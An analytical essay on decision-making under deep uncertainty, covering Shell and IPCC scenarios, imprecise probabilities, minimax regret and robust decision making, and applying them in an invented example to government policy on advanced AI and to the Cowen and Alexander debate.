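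Defenders of scenario planning often reply that prediction was never the aim. Harvard Business Review (2013) makes this point about Shell, and *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) describes scenarios as credible stories that help a company prepare for a range of futures. That may be true, but then it is not obvious what would count as the method failing. A company that wants to know whether its scenarios were useful could write down its plans before the exercise and check afterwards which plans it changed and how the changes turned out.

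### Climate scenarios without probabilities

The sharpest dispute over leaving out probabilities was in climate research. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses that research, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. Their developers used six computer models and a wide range of assumptions, and held that nobody could assign a likelihood to any of the scenarios.

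The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in 2001. According to a summary by the IPCC (2007), he thought experts should supply the probabilities because decision-makers would otherwise inevitably make up their own, without the techniques experts can use to control well-known biases. Two of the scenarios' developers, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess which is most likely.

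One argument against assigning probabilities was that emissions depend on choices people have not yet made, including choices they make because of the scenarios. A forecast of high emissions might persuade governments to cut them. *Global-Change Scenarios* describes how this can produce a contradiction. Suppose analysts leave out the highest emissions because they expect governments to adopt strict policies. A government then looks at the remaining scenarios, sees only moderate warming, and decides that strict policies are unnecessary.

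This difficulty mainly affects people whose decisions change emissions. An engineer designing a sea wall has no influence over world climate policy, so she can reasonably ask how likely a given policy is, as she would with any other uncertain event.

Schneider was largely right about how people would use the scenarios. The IPCC had published six scenarios in 1992, and nearly all later analyses used only one or two. Most analyses based on the 40 scenarios it published in 2000 used two or three. *Global-Change Scenarios* also warns that when developers offer a high, a middle and a low scenario, users tend to ignore the outer two and treat the middle one as a confident forecast. Many developers therefore offer an even number. A researcher who runs only one scenario in effect treats it as certain, whatever its developers intended.

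The IPCC's later scenarios led to a public quarrel over this. The highest of them, RCP8.5, is named for a warming effect of 8.5 watts per square metre in 2100. Many studies presented it as "business as usual", a label that the IPCC's first report had used for a high-emission scenario in 1990. In January 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that the label was misleading. RCP8.5 assumed that coal use would grow about fivefold by 2100, and they wanted researchers to call it an unlikely worst case. Mann (2020) criticised the article in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, describing Hausfather as arguing that business as usual would probably lead to only about 3°C of warming, rather than the 3 to 5°C typically cited.

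The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to drop the phrase "business as usual" but doubted that this would achieve much. Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020), in *Reply to Hausfather and Peters*, defended RCP8.5 as neither problematic nor misleading. They had shown earlier that year that total emissions since 2005 had stayed very close to it. But the IPCC's pathways hardly differ in their first 15 years, so this match has a likelihood ratio near 1 and is weak evidence about coal use in 2080.

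The IPCC had not said how likely RCP8.5 was, so many readers relied on its label. Even a rough probability range would have given them something better to use, or at least to dispute.

The IPCC still generally avoids putting probabilities on emissions scenarios, according to *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024). It does give probabilities for physical processes that scientists understand fairly well. In its latest full assessment, it gave them for the parts of sea-level rise in which it had at least medium confidence, and described the less understood behaviour of ice sheets separately. It also reported the range of dates by which the sea might reach a given height. This helps an engineer whose sea wall works up to a rise of one metre, because she mostly needs to know how soon that could happen.

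Other researchers are still trying to estimate the missing probabilities for emissions and their effects, as in the EDHEC Climate Institute's *How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios* (2025).

### Attaching forecasts to scenarios

Tetlock and the foresight researcher Peter Scoblic proposed a way to combine scenarios with forecasts, and *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic, 2020) presents it as a tool for American national security. Scenarios cover so many futures that an official may not know which to prepare for. Forecasts are too narrow, because forecasters can only give useful probabilities on questions that pass the "clairvoyance test", meaning that someone who could see the future could answer without asking what the question meant. Officials want to know whether China will threaten American interests over the coming decades, but that question is too vague to pass the test, unlike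 the question of whether a clash with the Chinese navy will kill at least two Americans by 31 December.

Scoblic and Tetlock suggested writing a cluster of short-range questions for each long-range scenario. They took four scenarios for China in 2050, from "triumphant" to "imploding", from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. For the triumphant one, they asked whether China would control Itu Aba, an island held by Taiwan, at the end of 2020. They also asked whether China's economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023, and when its international broadcaster would overtake Voice of America in Africa. Officials would not have to wait for the answers, because a rise from 10% to 20% in the estimated probability of China controlling Itu Aba would already be a useful warning.

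The economic question shows how hard it is to write good questions. Growth above 10% was improbable in all four scenarios, and China's economy grew by about 5% in 2023. Suppose growth above 10% had a 4% chance if China was on course to triumph and no chance otherwise. A "yes" would have been decisive, but the "no" has a likelihood ratio of 0.96, so it should hardly change anyone's mind. A threshold nearer 5% would probably have separated the scenarios better.

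*Future Indices* describes how the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, used a simplified version of the method on its forecasting site. CSET chose measurable quantities related to each large scenario and combined the forecasts for them. This makes the scenarios easier to monitor, but it can't settle disputes like the one about extinction from AI, where the two sides found few short-term questions whose answers would bring them much closer together.

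### Using a range of probabilities

Economists use the term "uncertainty" for situations in which nobody can establish the odds. Scoblic (2021), in *Managing Geopolitical Risks Through Strategic Foresight*, quotes the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished uncertainty from risk. People face risk when they know how outcomes are distributed in a group of cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics, as with house fires.

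The effects of advanced AI are uncertain in Knight's sense. A forecaster can still have an opinion about them and bet on it, but she can't point to a probability distribution that everyone else ought to accept.

A forecaster who cannot defend a single probability can use an imprecise one, giving a lower and an upper figure and refusing to choose between the numbers in the range. For example, if her range for an AI takeoff is 5 to 30%, she would pay up to 5p for a ticket that pays £1 if it happens, and would sell such a ticket for 30p or more. At prices in between, she would neither buy nor sell.

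She updates by applying Bayes' rule to every probability in the range. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises 5% to 34% and 30% to 81%. The range is now wider in percentage points, but its upper end is about 2.4 times its lower end, down from six times. If she had started from complete ignorance, with a range from 0 to 100%, the same evidence would have left the range unchanged. She therefore has to rule out some probabilities at the start to learn anything from evidence.

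A decision-maker who can defend only a range of probabilities can still prefer one policy to another if it has a higher expected value at every probability in the range. If the better policy depends on which probability is used, she needs a further rule.

### Three policies under three scenarios

Suppose a government can expand the use of AI quickly, restrict it, or hedge by expanding more slowly while paying for safety research and emergency plans. The scenarios are takeoff, gradual change and plateau. The table gives invented net benefits in billions of pounds, counting "restrict" as zero. The expected values are based on splitting the probability left after takeoff equally between gradual change and plateau.

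| Policy | Takeoff | Gradual change | Plateau | Expected value, takeoff 5% | Takeoff 20% | Takeoff 30% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expand | −100 | 60 | 20 | 33 | 12 | −2 | 100 |
| Hedge | −40 | 40 | 10 | 22 | 12 | 5.5 | 40 |
| Restrict | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

"Expand" has the highest expected value if the probability of takeoff is below 20%, "hedge" if it is between 20% and about 38%, and "restrict" if it is higher. A forecaster whose range is 5 to 30% can therefore reject "restrict" but can't choose between the other two.

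Regret is the difference between what a policy achieves in a scenario and what the best policy for that scenario would have achieved. In a takeoff, "restrict" does best, so the regret is 100 for "expand" and 40 for "hedge". In gradual change, "expand" does best, so the regret is 20 for "hedge" and 60 for "restrict". The minimax regret rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest, which here is "hedge". Wack's team used regret informally in 1973, when they wrote two "phantom" scenarios in which the oil disruption came five or 15 years late, to see how much Shell would regret preparing too early.

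The two methods give different answers whenever the chance of takeoff is below 20% or above about 38%, because minimax regret doesn't use probabilities. It selects "hedge" even if the chance of takeoff is one in a million, at a cost of about £15 billion in expected value. Whoever includes takeoff in the table therefore makes the important judgment about how likely it is.

Adding a policy that nobody would choose can also change which policy minimax regret favours, even if it brings no new information about AI. Suppose an adviser adds a crash programme of defences, which gains 50 in a takeoff and loses 50 in the other scenarios. Its largest regret is 110, so the government rejects it. But it is now the best policy for a takeoff, so the regret of hedging in that scenario rises from 40 to 90. The largest regret for "restrict" is still 60, so the rule now favours it.

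Expected value avoids both problems but needs a probability, though not an exact one. The government only has to know whether takeoff is more or less likely than 20%. If it can't say how to divide the remaining probability between gradual change and plateau, the threshold between expanding and hedging lies somewhere from 14 to 25%. People who put takeoff at 1% and at 10% don't need to settle their disagreement, because the government should expand in either case.

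The thresholds also depend on the size of the losses. If a takeoff caused a loss of 1,000 under "expand" instead of 100, and hedging still kept the loss to 40, the government should hedge at any probability of takeoff above about 1.5%. When one possible outcome is human extinction, people may disagree about the size of the loss as much as about its probability.

### Starting from the policy

Real decisions involve many more than three scenarios. *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) recommends robust decision making. Robert Lempert and others developed this method at RAND for "deep uncertainty", in which people do not know or cannot agree on how a system works, what probabilities to give its inputs, or how to value the results.

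Lempert and colleagues start with a policy, whereas the usual approach is to estimate the probabilities first and then look for the policy with the best expected value. A computer tests the policy under thousands of combinations of assumptions. The analysts look for what the runs in which it does badly have in common, and for inexpensive changes that would protect against those conditions. They ask only at the end how likely the remaining dangers would have to be before a different policy became the better choice. The 20% in the example is a threshold of this kind.

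In an earlier study of climate policy, Lempert and Michael Schlesinger found that the best near-term choice depended mainly on the probability of severe climate damage and the probability of a highly variable climate. The other uncertainties they considered made little difference. Such a finding can greatly reduce argument, because experts can concentrate on the probabilities that affect the decision.

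*The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* reports that the US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states used the method to look for ways to protect water supplies in the Colorado River Basin, and that Costa Rica used it to evaluate its climate commitments. Flood planners in New Zealand and the Netherlands use a related method. They work out which conditions would make a plan fail, such as a sea-level rise of 30 centimetres, and prepare the next step before those conditions occur. These cases show that officials find the methods practical. They are weaker evidence that the decisions were better, for the same reason that Shell's success was.

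Analysts still have to choose the models, the ranges of assumptions and the policies to compare. Lempert and colleagues admit that their approach is in many respects more subjective than the usual one, because someone must decide openly which futures to remain exposed to. The computer also can't test a policy in the catch-all scenarios, because nobody has described them. Where scientists understand a problem well, or there are few ways to hedge, Lempert and colleagues think estimating probabilities first is probably more useful.

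Hedging also works best when there is time to adjust. The IPCC's 2001 report said the relevant question was which course is best for the near term. That is sensible when seas rise over decades and governments can revise their plans. A fast AI takeoff might leave governments only months to revise them.

### Cowen's case for going ahead

Some people treat ignorance about AI's effects as a reason to go ahead with it. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, points out that nobody at the start of printing or of the fossil fuel era had much idea of the changes to come. He thinks people are no better at foreseeing the effects of AI. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as quite unlikely. He also thinks that people who reason at length about the future become too pessimistic, because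 it is easier to imagine how things could fall apart than how they will hold together. He concludes that we should "take the plunge", although he supports work on making AI safe and has funded some of it.

Scott Alexander replied to Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). The fallacy is to argue that because nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine. Alexander thought things would probably be fine, but only because he put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33%. He could not find a strong version of Cowen's argument. He tested three possible versions by imagining that astronomers had spotted a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth.

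Cowen might mean that hardly anything kills a whole species, so we should assume that low base rate until someone proves otherwise. But nobody has a base rate for alien starships. For AI, Alexander contrasts about a hundred major inventions that did not wipe us out with about a dozen cases in which a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor.

Cowen might instead mean that extinction is one of perhaps 100 possibilities and so has a chance of about 1%. The aliens could be scientists, missionaries or traders, or they could be dead. But if every possibility on the list gets an equal probability, anyone can lower the estimated danger by inventing more kinds of harmless alien.

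Or he might mean that people should assume there is no danger until someone proves there is. Alexander compares this to early advice about Covid-19, when nobody had studied whether the virus spread between people, so there was no evidence that it did.

These replies are convincing, but Alexander then makes a mistake similar to the one about the aliens. He says that someone with no information about a statement should give it a 50% probability. By that rule, "the aliens will kill us", "the aliens will trade with us" and "the aliens will ignore us" would each get 50%, or 150% in total.

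He also leaves out what may be Cowen's best argument. Cowen expects readers to ask whether they would board a plane if they were radically uncertain whether it could land. He answers that they can't stay on the ground, because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway. Uncertainty alone is therefore no reason to stop AI if stopping is as uncertain as continuing.

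This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that a pause would be safe, so "restrict" should not have a zero in every column of the table. But the same argument gives no reason to prefer expanding to hedging, and Cowen's support for safety research is a form of hedging. To get from agnosticism to taking the plunge, he predicts that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad, that it could extend American power, and that international cooperation won't happen. These predictions are inconsistent with radical agnosticism, which should also make a confident optimist less confident.

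### Probabilities a government can defend in public

In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, Cowen (2023) also says that people worried about AI need a more convincing case, and that they are too ready to reduce freedom and strengthen the state to prevent something far from certain.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a more careful version of this argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a government acting on a forecast, unlike a person betting on a horse, has to be able to explain it to the public, because a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The explanation matters most when a policy imposes large burdens that fall much more heavily on some people than on others. Their example is a restriction on releasing AI models openly, which would hurt the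 companies and users who benefit from them. Since they think forecasters can't justify any particular probability of extinction from AI, they conclude that governments should not base such policies on one.

The obvious reply is that a government that decides against a precaution is assuming the risk is low enough to accept, and it can't justify that estimate to a sceptic either. If AI did cause a disaster, the victims would include people who had reasonably rejected the belief that it was safe. Schneider's objection also applies, since officials given no probability will probably use one of their own. And governments already act on dangers that are unlikely and hard to measure. *Global-Change Scenarios* notes that health, safety and national security policies routinely deal with severe risks that people judge to be much less than 1% likely.

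Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the two cases are not equal, because a state needs a reason to restrict people but not to leave them alone. That is a respectable view about liberty, but it concerns who bears the burden of proof and gives no evidence about the size of the risk. It is also most persuasive when people endanger only themselves, whereas the worry here is harm to others.

A government can meet their demand for public reasons more easily by defending the policy instead of the probability. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* describes this as a general aim of such methods, because people can often agree on what to do when they can't agree on the underlying facts. In the invented example, one citizen gives takeoff a 1% chance and another gives it 40%. By the first citizen's estimate, hedging is about £14 billion worse than their favourite policy,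 and restricting AI is £39 billion worse. By the second's estimate, hedging is about £1 billion worse than their favourite. A government could explain the hedge to both of them without saying who is right about takeoff.

A ban on open models would be harder to defend in this way. It would heavily burden particular companies and users, and whether it was worth that burden would depend largely on the disputed probability.
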